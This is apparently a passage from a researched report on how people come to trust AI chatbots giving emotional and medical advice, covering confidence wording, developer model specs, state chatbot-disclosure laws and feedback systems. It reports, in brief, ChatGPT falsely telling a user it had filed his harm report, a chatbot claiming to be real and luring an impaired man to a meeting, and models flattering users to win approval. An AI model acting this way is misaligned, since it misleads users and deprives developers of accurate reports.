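| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm quite sure it's" | 92% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the order of neighbouring phrases may be due to chance. But the gap between 4% and 92% is far too large to be due to chance. "I'm not sure" made people reject nearly everything. If a model attached it to answers that were right 70% of the time, most of the advice its users rejected would be good.

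In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimate models' accuracy when they read standard explanations. In a second experiment, they chose the wording of each explanation to match the model's internal confidence in its answer. People's confidence then came closer to the model's real accuracy for all three models tested, and people got better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

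How well a model can state its limits in conversation depends on how well it recognises its own mistakes. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes between estimating an average error rate and identifying which answers are wrong. A model that reports 75% confidence in each of 100 answers, and gets 75 right, has estimated its average error rate exactly, but its confidence reports give no indication of which 25 answers are wrong.

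Researchers measure the second ability with a score called AUROC, which is the chance that the model was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen incorrect one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Published scores on realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. In that range, the model's confidence in correct and incorrect answers overlaps so much that withholding doubtful answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% would also discard more than half of its correct answers. Adding "I'm not sure" to those answers instead would cast doubt on just as many correct ones.

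Much of the uncertainty in the office worker's case is about her own history rather than general facts. A model can be justifiably certain that doctors usually lower the dose in steps but have no information about what happened when she last stopped. "You haven't told me whether you've tried this before" is true however well the model judges its own knowledge. It shows her what to discuss with her prescriber, though not whether the rest of the reply is sound.

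The same applies to advice about relationships, where there may be no correct answer for the model to be sure of. If a user describes a quarrel with her sister, the model could state that its reply is based only on her side of the story. That is more specific than "I may be wrong", and it gives her a reason to ask someone who was there.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2026 edition has five central values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values because their instructions can't cover every situation.

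Three of the values apply directly to stated limits. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care includes following relevant professional norms. The longer reply to the office worker would satisfy all three, while the two-sentence refusal would do little to help her choose.

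In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage about users who might later regret a decision, such as sending an angry email. The model may raise overlooked consequences and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its guess about what she would eventually decide as her actual decision. Similarly, if a user is considering stopping an antidepressant, the model should tell her about withdrawal and relapse but leave the choice to her.

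The values can conflict, as Mowshowitz points out. Suppose the office worker says she has made up her mind and wants a schedule for reducing the dose. Respect for her agency is a reason to give her one, since she may otherwise stop overnight, but harm minimisation is a reason to hold back, since she could follow the schedule instead of calling her prescriber. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers and so don't show the model what to do in difficult cases. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

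A company's interests also influence these rules. The overview of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as one of three goals, alongside helping users and preventing serious harm. A refusal can protect the company without helping the user. However, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) rejects optimising for revenue or for time on site that doesn't benefit users. This matters for emotional support because sending users elsewhere for help would conflict with a goal of prolonging conversations.

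Mowshowitz contrasts Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue, with OpenAI's rules of action. The version of the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 also includes some specific defaults. Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look elsewhere. It should normally suggest professional help when someone discusses personal struggles, but if there are no signs of risk, a user who only wants to vent can ask it not to. In the audit by Flathers and colleagues, where nobody made such a request, the Claude models recommended a professional in 86% to 99% of replies to patients.

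OpenAI also tests for emotional reliance. Search Engine Journal reports that the company defines this as signs of an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. When a user seems to treat ChatGPT as a main source of emotional support, the model should encourage them to talk to other people and seek professional help. In *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI added emotional reliance to the baseline safety tests for its future models.

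The same update covered psychosis, mania, self-harm and suicide, and drew on advice from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the desired behaviour. That is a large improvement, but the number of failures that remain depends on the starting rate. A rate of 10 failures per 100 difficult conversations would fall to between 2 and 3.5, and a rate of 40 would fall to between 8 and 14.

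These tests grade the model's replies, so they can't show whether users come to rely on it less. A reply that encourages a lonely user to call a friend passes whether or not she calls, and it assumes that she has a friend to call. The model would do better to first ask who is in her life and, if she has nobody, help her find a group or service she could contact this week.

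## Required reminders that the chatbot is not human

Developers choose most of the limits their models state, but lawmakers have started to require that users be told they are talking to an AI. Twelve American states have passed laws on companion chatbots, and all twelve include some duty to tell users this, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

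### How a reminder is supposed to work

Alex Bores, a New York lawmaker, explained the reason for reminders in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*. He said that people know a companion is an AI but start to treat it as human and react accordingly. This sometimes leads to emotional attachment, and he said a reminder interrupts the process.

A user may believe that a person is typing, in which case she learns something from the notice. Or she may know that it is a chatbot but not have this in mind at one in the morning, when it has just written that it missed her. The notice can then work only if it reminds her at the right moment and thinking about the fact weakens her attachment. The weaker attachment would then have to lead her to check the chatbot's advice more often, or to phone her sister instead.

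Some users do seem to half-forget that the chatbot is not human, as the diary study by Volpato and colleagues suggested. That does not establish whether a reminder would have changed their attachment to it.

### What the laws require

New York's rule is the simplest. Its official text, the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), requires companies to tell every user, in speech or writing, that they are not communicating with a human. Companies must give this notice at the start of an interaction, though they need only do so once a day, and must repeat it at least every three hours if the interaction continues.

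California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), is narrower. A company must notify users that its chatbot is not human only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must tell her that she is interacting with AI. At least every three hours, it must also remind her that the chatbot is not human and that she should take a break. An earlier draft, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, would have reminded all users at the start and every three hours.

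California will soon replace its rules for minors with SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text. From July 2027, companies that allow children to use their companion chatbots must repeat an AI notice "periodically" during long interactions, in language suited to children. They must also set default limits of one hour per session and two hours a day, which only a parent can change. A child on these default settings would never have reached a three-hour reminder.

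Eichen and Leong (2026) write in *Adam's Law* that the law repeals SB 243's rules for minors and takes effect on January 1, 2027, but that most of the new duties start on July 1. If the repeal applies from January, California will not require regular reminders for minors during those six months.

Washington's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires a notice at the start of every interaction and at least every three hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *Washington Will Bar AI Companion Bots From Guilt-Tripping Kids* (2026). The interval drops to an hour if the company knows the user is under 18 or aims the chatbot at minors, but the law does not require an age check.

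MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) groups the states by how often they require reminders. It predates Hawaii's law.

| Minimum frequency during a long interaction | States |
|---|---|
| Every three hours for all users | Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island |
| Every three hours for adults, every hour for minors | Connecticut, Washington |
| Every three hours, for minors only | California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon |

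Few people talk to a chatbot for three hours without stopping, and nobody in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged anywhere near three hours a day. Most users will therefore see only the opening notice. Someone in New York who talks to a companion chatbot for 40 minutes every night would see 30 opening notices in a month and no three-hour reminder. With that much repetition, users may stop noticing the notice, as people do with other repeated warnings.

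The office worker might never see a reminder, because she uses a general assistant and states differ on whether that counts as a companion. Eichen and Leong expect California's definition to cover some general chatbots, because it depends on whether a system can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, not on how the company markets it. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska use broader wording that covers any bot that simulates human conversation, with exceptions for business and other narrow uses. But even if California's law covers her chatbot, the company would not have to tell her it isn't human, because no reasonable person who opened it to repair a spreadsheet would think it was.

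Utah's HB 452, as passed in 2025, requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI before a person first uses them, again if the person returns after a week away, and whenever the person asks. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, due to apply from August 2026 under the Act's original timetable, covers all AI systems that interact directly with people. Providers must make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI no later than the first interaction, unless this is obvious to a reasonably attentive person. The Act does not require providers to repeat the notice.

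Some states also restrict what the chatbot itself may claim. Tobey and colleagues report that Washington requires companies to prevent a chatbot from expressly claiming to be human to any user, while several other states have this rule only for minors. New York joined those states in October 2026 with a separate law on minors. The law bars 12 categories of unsafe features, including chatbots that pretend to be human (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The state attorney general can sue over violations, and the penalties could include shutting the chatbot down (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

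### The argument that reminders could do harm

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, argued against relying on reminders that a chatbot is not human in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. Their opinion paper draws on other people's research and does not test a reminder. They accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts but think badly timed ones could hurt people who are already isolated. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises the argument.

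They point out that people in relationships with chatbots already know that their companions aren't human and form strong attachments anyway. They cite several studies that found this, and the teenagers' posts that Namvarpour and colleagues analysed fit the same pattern. This is good evidence that knowledge alone doesn't prevent attachment. It is weaker evidence about reminders, because studies of attached users leave out anyone who was put off by knowing that the chatbot wasn't human. Bores agrees that users know this but claims that they stop thinking about it. Researchers can't test that by asking users whether their companion is human, because the question itself reminds them.

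Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also argue that a reminder could strengthen attachment. People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip about them, and confiding in someone is known to increase closeness. Both points are plausible, and one of the young adults in the workshop on AI "nutrition labels" preferred chatbots to friends for this reason. But we lack evidence that a reminder makes people confide more than they already do. If users already know they are talking to a chatbot, the reminder gives them no new reason to confide. It could still encourage them by bringing to mind that the chatbot won't judge or gossip, but if reminders can influence people that way, they might also interrupt attachment, as Bores hopes.

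The two researchers' strongest point is probably that reminders may cause distress. They cite research on a "bittersweet paradox", in which people feel supported by a chatbot but sad that it is artificial. Someone who opens a companion app because she has nobody else may feel even more alone when a notice reminds her that the chatbot is not human. The research shows that such sadness exists, but not how much a one-line notice adds to it or how long it lasts. Some sad users might phone a friend, but others might not have one.

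They fear that, in the most extreme cases, a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to join the chatbot in its own reality. Campos-Castillo notes that one young person who died by suicide had expressed that wish in a final message. In an interview with Higley (2026), *Ask the expert*, she adds that two teenagers who died had both written a phrase from an online community about "shifting" to alternate realities, though she says it is unclear whether these ideas led to risky chatbot use or whether other troubles led to both. These deaths are a reason to word reminders carefully, but they don't show that a reminder prompted the wish. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as living in another reality arguably needs a correction more than most users do, though preferably from a person.

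The wording of the reminder may matter a great deal. Campos-Castillo describes New York's notice as stating that the AI "is unable to feel human emotion", which a lonely user could find harsh. The law's notification section doesn't contain those words and requires only a statement that the user is not communicating with a human. A company could therefore comply with a gentler sentence and add a helpline number.

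Campos-Castillo said in February 2026 that there was no clear evidence that reminders stop people from forming attachments. The experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which a plain AI label had no detectable effect, is fairly close to a test of whether they do. But each participant had only one short conversation, so the result is weak evidence about someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

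The new laws may not produce the missing evidence. From July 2027, SB 243 requires companies to report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, but only on the number of crisis referrals and their suicide protocols. Adam's Law requires companies to test whether children and parents can find and use the safety features. Those tests could show whether a child notices a reminder, but not whether the child becomes less attached to the chatbot. To find that out, a company could randomly vary the timing and wording of reminders, then compare users' loneliness and contact with other people some months later.

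### A chatbot introduced as "Sam"

*Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment by Gabriella Warren-Smith, Guy Laban and colleagues on how people respond when the same chatbot seems more or less human. Each of 22 adults talked, in random order, to two chatbots that followed the same script. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant named Sam. Both asked about everyday personal subjects, including health, work, social life and goals.

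People wrote longer answers to Sam and felt they had disclosed more. They found Sam more comforting and thought it more capable of feeling and acting. Yet most suspected both were chatbots. The introduction changed their behaviour even though few seem to have believed it, which supports Bores's view that people can respond in ways that don't match what they know.

The result also counts against the idea that reminders make people confide more, since people disclosed less to the chatbot with the mechanical label. But longer answers aren't necessarily more intimate. Answers to D12 expressed stronger emotions, both positive and negative, and people rated D12 as slightly friendlier. The questions were also fairly neutral, and someone with a secret she is ashamed of may well prefer a listener that can't think less of her.

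Trust did not differ significantly between the two chatbots. With 22 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a difference, although having each person talk to both chatbots made it more sensitive than comparing two separate groups. The researchers also changed the name and the description together, so either could explain the results. Hearing an introduction once, before a short conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, is also very different from having a notice interrupt an established relationship.

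Even if reminders did make people disclose less, that could be good or bad. A user who shares less loses less if the company's data leaks, but she also gets worse advice because the chatbot has fewer facts. If the office worker stops before mentioning how ill she felt the last time she came off her tablets, the chatbot is less likely to warn her properly.

### Children, false beliefs and very long sessions

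The case for reminders is strongest where users may not know, or may no longer believe, that the chatbot is a machine. A young child chatting with a cartoon character may be unsure whether a person is behind it. A notice is easy to provide and tells her something an adult would take for granted, but it has to use words she understands. Adam's Law requires this, but the text of SB 243 does not. The argument is weaker for a 16-year-old, who probably knows already, though most of these laws treat everyone under 18 alike.

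Adults can be misled too. *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design* (Luria, 2025) cites a Reuters report about a cognitively impaired man who fell and died on his way to meet a chatbot. The chatbot had told him it was real and invited him to an apartment in New York City. A notice might have helped him, but only if he believed it over the chatbot. Washington's rule would address the cause more directly, because it makes the company responsible for preventing the chatbot from claiming to be human.

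A reminder that a chatbot is not human may not address a person's delusion about AI. Some users in the press stories that Pendse and colleagues recount believed that a chatbot was sentient, and a person can believe that while agreeing that it isn't human. Adam's Law requires reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from claiming to children that it is sentient, conscious or capable of emotion, but it doesn't extend this protection to adults with psychosis. A person who is already suspicious might even read a sudden official notice as a sign that someone wants to silence the chatbot. Clinicians could help to assess this risk before companies settle on the wording.

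A three-hour interval makes sense only for very long sessions. They would give the reinforcing loop that Dohnány and colleagues propose the most time to build, and by the third hour a vulnerable user may have heard no opinion but the chatbot's all evening. An interruption gives her a chance to go to bed or call someone. That break may matter more than being told that the chatbot is an AI. SB 243's reminders for minors combine the two, so even if they worked, it would be hard to tell which part had helped. A user can also dismiss a reminder and carry on, whereas a session limit guarantees the break.

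### What the reminder leaves out

Users don't learn what a chatbot does well or badly from a reminder that it is not human. MAI-DxO, an AI system, diagnosed difficult simulated cases far more accurately than physicians did, while a kind neighbour may know nothing about antidepressants. If the office worker reads "You are talking to an AI, not a human" above her question about stopping her tablets, it doesn't help her judge whether the answer is sound.

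She would learn more from "This AI doesn't know your medical history and can't check on you next week", which describes two differences between the chatbot and her prescriber that matter to her decision. Lawmakers could ask for a sentence like this when a conversation turns to medication or self-harm. It would be harder to write into law than a fixed notice, because it has to be accurate for each product and updated as the products improve.

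Several of the laws address competence by prohibiting companies from letting a companion chatbot present itself as a mental health professional. Colorado extends this ban to other licensed professionals, including dietitians and attorneys. Tobey and colleagues link these rules to concern that users trust AI too much when it appears to give professional advice. A chatbot that claims to be a therapist misleads users about its training and accountability as well as about being human, so the ban protects them from a more specific kind of over-trust. SB 243 also requires a notice that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors", but this wording is too vague for parents to know which minors or why.

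### Restricting AI therapy in Illinois

Every reminder depends on the user to notice it and judge what it means for her. In 2025, Illinois instead passed a law that restricts the service itself. As passed, the law bars companies from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy. Professionals may use AI for administrative work, but they may not leave therapeutic decisions or therapeutic conversations with clients to AI. A user in crisis doesn't have to weigh a warning, because the company should not be offering her the service.

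Other states apply similar rules to minors. According to Tobey and colleagues, Connecticut bars companies, with narrow exceptions, from offering minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot could offer mental health services. Adam's Law requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child, unless the chatbot is designed for that purpose and regulated as a medical device.

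A ban on AI therapy is weak because it depends on what counts as therapy. It can easily cover a company that sells a therapy chatbot, but most people who seek emotional support from AI use general assistants that nobody sells as therapy. If the specialised products leave a state and the general ones stay, a user with low mood may lose access to something like Therabot, which is supported by a randomised trial, and turn to a chatbot that nobody has tested for the purpose. That would be a bad outcome for someone who can't find a therapist. A ban makes more sense for tasks such as changing medication or managing a suicidal crisis, where a mistake can be fatal and the user's judgement may be at its worst.

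## Feedback that corrects trust over time

Banners, disclaimers, stated limits and reminders all reach a user before she knows how the chatbot's advice turned out. Corrective feedback comes afterwards.

### What has to happen for trust to adjust

The user first has to expect something definite, such as sleeping better within two weeks. She then has to see what happens, compare it with what she expected, and adjust how much she relies on the chatbot next time. The office worker using a spreadsheet goes through all these steps in seconds.

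Therapists go through similar steps, according to *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out* (de Jong, Conijn and colleagues, 2021). They compare information about a patient's progress with a goal, and a shortfall gives them a reason to change the treatment. They have to notice the shortfall first, so the researchers expect feedback to work better if it shows how much the patient should have improved by now than if it gives only a raw score.

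Someone who opens a chatbot at two in the morning rarely expects anything more specific than to feel better. She often does within minutes, but the problem itself may take months to improve, so she is likely to judge the chatbot by the relief.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that trust runs from 0 to 1 and a new user starts at 0.5. After each session, her trust moves a fifth of the way towards that session's result:

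new trust = old trust + 0.2 × (result − old trust)

Each session brings a lot of immediate relief (0.9) but does much less for the problem she came with (0.55).

| Sessions so far | Trust if she judges by relief | Trust if she judges by the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

If the right level of trust in the chatbot is 0.55, the user who judges it by relief over-trusts it by about 0.3 after ten sessions, and her error grows with further sessions. The two users learn in the same way and differ only in what they count as a result.

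Seeing the real outcome occasionally doesn't help her much. If every tenth session showed her how the problem was going, her trust would settle into a cycle, dropping from 0.89 to 0.82 and then climbing back over the next nine pleasant sessions. To have a lasting effect, follow-up has to be frequent or carry more weight than an ordinary session.

People do not always follow this formula. In the month-long trial in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, participants rated how helpful each conversation was on a 100-point scale. Ratings of emotional conversations fell by about 0.28 points per session relative to conversations about politics. Yet people who had emotional conversations relied on the AI more, by 7.2 points in the first week and 10.1 points in the fourth. Reliance here included acting on the AI's advice and wanting to discuss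 problems with it between sessions. These people seem to have noticed that the conversations were helping less without reducing their reliance on the AI, so seeing a result does not guarantee the last step, adjustment.

### Asking later how things turned out

Chatbots already ask for feedback, but usually too early. Volpato and colleagues found that after giving advice, chatbots often asked users what they thought of it, for instance which of several approaches best suited their situation. Users who have not yet tried the approaches can only say which one sounds right.

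She would learn more if the chatbot followed up later with a question such as, "Two weeks ago you planned to ask your manager for a lighter workload. Did you, and what happened?" It would also help to record beforehand what she expects, because people can easily forget what they had hoped for. If she never spoke to her manager, she can't judge from the outcome whether the advice was good, though her not acting on it may mean it was hard to follow.

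This requires the chatbot to remember earlier conversations, which conflicts with the American Psychological Association's recommendation to limit memory. The developer would also get answers only from people who return. Someone may stop using the chatbot because the conversation with her manager went badly, or because her problem is solved.

The developer could also tell users about past errors in factual advice. If it discovers that an earlier version gave wrong information about withdrawal from a drug, it could notify the people who received that answer. The office worker would then learn about a mistake she could not have noticed herself. Without such information, experience may teach people very little, as in the skin-lesion experiment, where trust was no better calibrated after 15 cases. But the developer can't send corrections for advice that clinicians disagree about, which includes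 much of emotional support.

### Tracking symptoms with a questionnaire

A chatbot could ask users to complete a standard questionnaire such as the PHQ-9 every few weeks and show them the results. Kendrick, Dowrick and colleagues (2024), in *Depression follow-up monitoring with the PHQ-9*, tested something similar with 529 patients who had a new episode of depression, at general practices in England and Wales. In practices randomly assigned to monitoring, patients completed the PHQ-9 soon after diagnosis, and their doctors were asked to repeat it 10 to 35 days later. Patients also received written feedback on their scores and a list of treatments to discuss.

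Monitoring did not significantly reduce depression after 12 weeks. The difference was 0.46 points on a second depression scale, the BDI-II, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.16 points better to 1.26 points worse. Monitored patients reported a slightly better quality of life after 26 weeks, and the trial could not rule out a worthwhile effect on depression by then. Only 40.9% of them had a follow-up PHQ-9 in their doctor's records, so the results partly reflect busy doctors forgetting the questionnaire. Automating the questionnaires would avoid this, and Kendrick and colleagues recommend that future trials do so and give more specific advice.

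The patients without extra monitoring show why a symptom graph could mislead a chatbot user. Their average BDI-II score fell from 22.4 to 16.9 at 12 weeks and 14.7 at 26 weeks. Depression often lifts with time and ordinary care, and people tend to seek help when they feel worst. If one of these patients had also talked to a chatbot every night, her graph would have shown a steady fall in symptoms, and she might well have credited the chatbot. Tracking symptoms could then increase over-trust, especially because the scores come from a medical questionnaire.

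More advanced feedback systems in psychotherapy compare each patient with earlier patients who started out similarly. In *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes*, de Jong, Douglas and colleagues (2024) explain that such a system draws a curve of expected recovery. When a patient's symptoms are much worse than the curve predicts, the system alerts the therapist and labels the patient "not on track".

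A chatbot could use the same method, but the choice of earlier patients would matter. If the curve came from other users of the same chatbot, a user whose progress matched the curve would learn only that she was doing as well as they were. To find out whether the chatbot was helping, she would need to know how similar people do without it.

### What trials with human therapists found

Therapists also need feedback to correct their expectations. The 2024 review by de Jong and colleagues describes a study in which clinicians predicted which of 550 patients would get worse. They named 3, but 40 deteriorated. Despite their training and years of experience, these clinicians failed to predict most of the deterioration, so a distressed user may well miss it too.

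Another trial in the review comes close to measuring calibration. At the first, fifth and tenth sessions, therapists estimated each patient's chance of improving. Those who received no feedback were too optimistic every time. Therapists who received progress scores remained just as optimistic, but their estimates were closer to the truth because their patients did better. Only therapists who also received warning signals and problem-solving tools had lowered their expectations by the tenth session.

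Most trials measured patients' symptoms rather than therapists' expectations. *Feedback-informed treatment versus usual psychological treatment for depression and anxiety* (Delgadillo, de Jong and Lucock, 2018) reports one of the larger trials, with 77 therapists and 2,233 patients in England's National Health Service. An algorithm alerted a randomly chosen half of the therapists when a patient was not on track and prompted them to discuss the case with a supervisor. Among patients who were not on track, those whose therapists received alerts finished with milder symptoms. The difference was about one point on the PHQ-9, which runs from 0 to 27.

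The table gives effects on symptoms in standard deviations.

| Evidence | All patients | Patients not on track |
|---|---|---|
| de Jong and colleagues, 2021: 58 studies, 21,699 patients | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Range across meta-analyses in the 2024 review | 0.07 to 0.40 | 0.17 to 0.53 |
| Feedback with problem-solving tools, same review | – | 0.35 to 0.49 |
| Delgadillo and colleagues | – | 0.23 (depression), 0.19 (anxiety) |

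An effect of 0.15 means the average patient whose therapist received feedback ended up better off than about 56% of patients whose therapist did not. This effect is small, but the feedback is inexpensive and also slightly reduced dropout. The true effect may be smaller, because many trials measured success with the same questionnaire they used for the feedback. Patients who repeatedly fill in the same questionnaire may learn what answers their therapist hopes for.

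Alerts also seem to need guidance on how to respond. The therapists in the English trial had learned how to deal with obstacles to recovery and could consult supervisors. The 2024 review cites other research in which alerts without such guidance brought no benefit and may have demoralised people. In some studies of patients with very severe disorders, feedback had no effect or possibly did harm.

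A chatbot that detects no improvement after several weeks should do more than report it, because "Your score has not changed in a month" could sound to a lonely user like proof that she is beyond help. The chatbot could add that many people need a different kind of help, offer a summary for her to show a doctor, and name a service that would see her soon. This would also correct her trust in the chatbot by making clear that the nightly conversations are not solving the problem, even if she enjoys them.

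Online therapy would be a closer parallel to AI emotional support than face-to-face treatment, but a recent trial of feedback in online therapy was inconclusive because it recruited too few participants. *Randomized controlled trial on feedback-informed internet-delivered psychodynamic therapy for adolescents with depression* (2026) used an algorithm to look for participants who were unlikely to respond by the third week. The researchers planned to assign half of these adolescents to an adapted programme with extra chats, phone calls or shorter modules.

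In all these studies, a trained professional was there to act on the feedback, whereas a chatbot user may be on her own. Even professionals often ignore feedback. The 2024 review reports that in some trials up to half the clinicians did not use it to guide treatment, and in one trial a third never opened a report. Chatbot users will probably skip a progress graph at least as often.

### CRiDiT: estimating trust during a conversation

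Outcomes are known only later, so some researchers are trying to detect misplaced trust as it happens. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that keeps two running estimates between 0 and 1, one of how much the user trusts the chatbot and one of how trustworthy the chatbot is. The system classifies the user as over-trusting if the first estimate exceeds the second by more than a set threshold, and as under-trusting if it falls short by more than that threshold.

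About 85% of the weight in the trust estimate comes from whether the user accepts or rejects each answer. The rest comes from her ratings, such as those of the answer's reliability and her own confidence. The trustworthiness estimate starts at 0.925, the underlying model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and changes when a hidden observer records an event. In the study, observers deliberately added flaws to some answers and told the model to correct or explain others.

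Fifteen people used the system, five each for tasks in hiring, finance and law. An excerpt from one session, with a participant who had no legal training, shows how the estimates change.

| Step | What happened | User's trust | Chatbot's trustworthiness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The session began | 0.658 | 0.925 | −0.267 |
| 4 | The user's trust rose, although the previous answer was flawed | 0.876 | 0.730 | +0.146 |
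| 5 | The observer introduced another flaw | 0.876 | 0.492 | +0.384 |
| 6 | The user responded to that flaw | 0.650 | 0.492 | +0.158 |
| 8 | The model corrected itself | 0.695 | 0.730 | −0.035 |

This participant reacted to the second flaw, but people's estimated trust stayed the same after 16 of 25 flawed answers.

When the system detected over-trust, it displayed the warning "Please verify the output carefully. The system can make mistakes." The warning did not appear to make people reconsider. The user's trust stayed the same on 21 of the 26 over-trust steps where the warning was the only intervention, and on 19 of the 29 steps where trust was well calibrated and the system showed no warning.

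Corrections narrowed the gap between the user's trust and the chatbot's estimated trustworthiness on all six over-trust steps where the observer used them. But they did so by raising the estimate, and the user's trust rose on three of the six. This narrowing was almost inevitable, because the system counts every correction as evidence in the chatbot's favour. Explanations that left the answer unchanged narrowed the gap on only one of four over-trust steps, and raised the user's trust on three.

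Correcting a wrong answer gives the user a better answer that she has more reason to trust, but it doesn't teach her to be more careful with the next one. A chatbot also can't always correct itself. If it lacks the office worker's medical history, it has no better answer to give about her antidepressant, and her trust can match its ability only if she relies on it less. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their design has no action that reliably reduces reliance.

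The study cannot show what works, because its 144 recorded steps came from only 15 people and the observers chose when to step in rather than doing so at random. Eight of the 21 interventions followed a recent drop in the user's trust, so any later change might have happened anyway. Ding and colleagues present the results as a description of their system, not of users in general.

The system began every session by classifying the user as under-trusting, because the chatbot's score of 0.925 on academic questions was higher than anyone's initial trust. But that score is weak evidence of how well the chatbot will do on a legal task, and even weaker evidence of whether it can advise someone on stopping a drug. When the system classified a user as under-trusting, it displayed a message that the chatbot generally performs well and that users can rely on it to be more efficient. In emotional support,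 a similar system could give the same encouragement to someone who was sensibly cautious about medication advice.

The alarm also went off too often. At the chosen thresholds, it flagged 103 of the 144 steps for some intervention, so users would get used to ignoring it. Ding and colleagues now want to start from evidence about the current task, or make no judgement until there is enough of it. For emotional support, that evidence would have to come from outcomes that are slow to appear and disputed, and the system was meant to avoid waiting for those.

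### Adjusting support and planning for a crisis

Pendse and colleagues propose three ways for users to influence the support they get from a chatbot. None has been tested in a trial, but each addresses a different weakness in the feedback users have now.

The first idea comes from psychiatry, where a doctor adjusts a drug and its dose based on the patient's reports. The proposed chatbot would regularly ask which approaches help and which feel wrong, and explain what kinds of support it can and can't offer. It could also show how the same conversation might have gone under another established type of therapy, so users wouldn't have to find out by trial and error.

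A psychiatrist asks whether the patient likes the drug, but she also watches for side effects and checks whether the illness is improving. A chatbot that adjusted only to what felt helpful would repeat the error in the invented example, and could end up agreeing with the user more each week. To avoid this, it would need to ask about the user's sleep, work and friends as well as the conversation.

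Pendse and colleagues also suggest adapting the advance directive, a document in which a person says how others should treat her in a future crisis. While she is well, a user could describe the signs that she is becoming ill and say what should happen then. She might ask the chatbot to question unusual beliefs, or to suggest that she call her brother. The chatbot could also ask about her friends and social life, and mention those people when she comes to it for support.

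Instructions that a user wrote months earlier could help when mania, or a reinforcing loop with the chatbot, has damaged the judgement that ordinary feedback depends on. They give the chatbot a reason not to take her reports at face value. But she may want to withdraw the instructions during the crisis, and the developer would have to decide in advance whether she can. A list of her symptoms and closest friends is also sensitive, so Pendse and colleagues recommend making the feature optional.

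### Reporting harm and getting an answer

The third proposal is a proper way to complain. Pendse and colleagues describe a man who believed that ChatGPT had misled him into delusions of saving the world. He tried to report this to OpenAI so that the company could protect other users. ChatGPT gave him the false impression that it had filed a report for him. When he contacted the support team himself, he received standard replies about personalisation settings and models making things up. He never learned whether anyone who could change the product had read his report.

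Under the proposal, a dedicated team would investigate such reports and tell the user why the chatbot behaved as it did. That would help the user make sense of what happened, and the developer would learn how the user fared afterwards, which ratings of single replies leave out. Complaints can't show how common a harm is, but one well-documented report can be enough for a developer to fix a fault.

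### When developers learn from approval

Developers face much the same problem as users. They train chatbots partly on human approval, for example by asking people which of two replies they prefer or by collecting thumbs-up ratings. Training then makes the preferred kind of reply more likely. If the office worker gives a thumbs-up to a reply that praises her decision to stop her tablets, the developer records a success but not the relapse four months later.

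A model can win approval by agreeing with its user. *Tailored to you* cites work by Cheng and others in which several models gave more flattering personal advice than people did. In follow-up experiments, this advice made people less inclined to be considerate of others.

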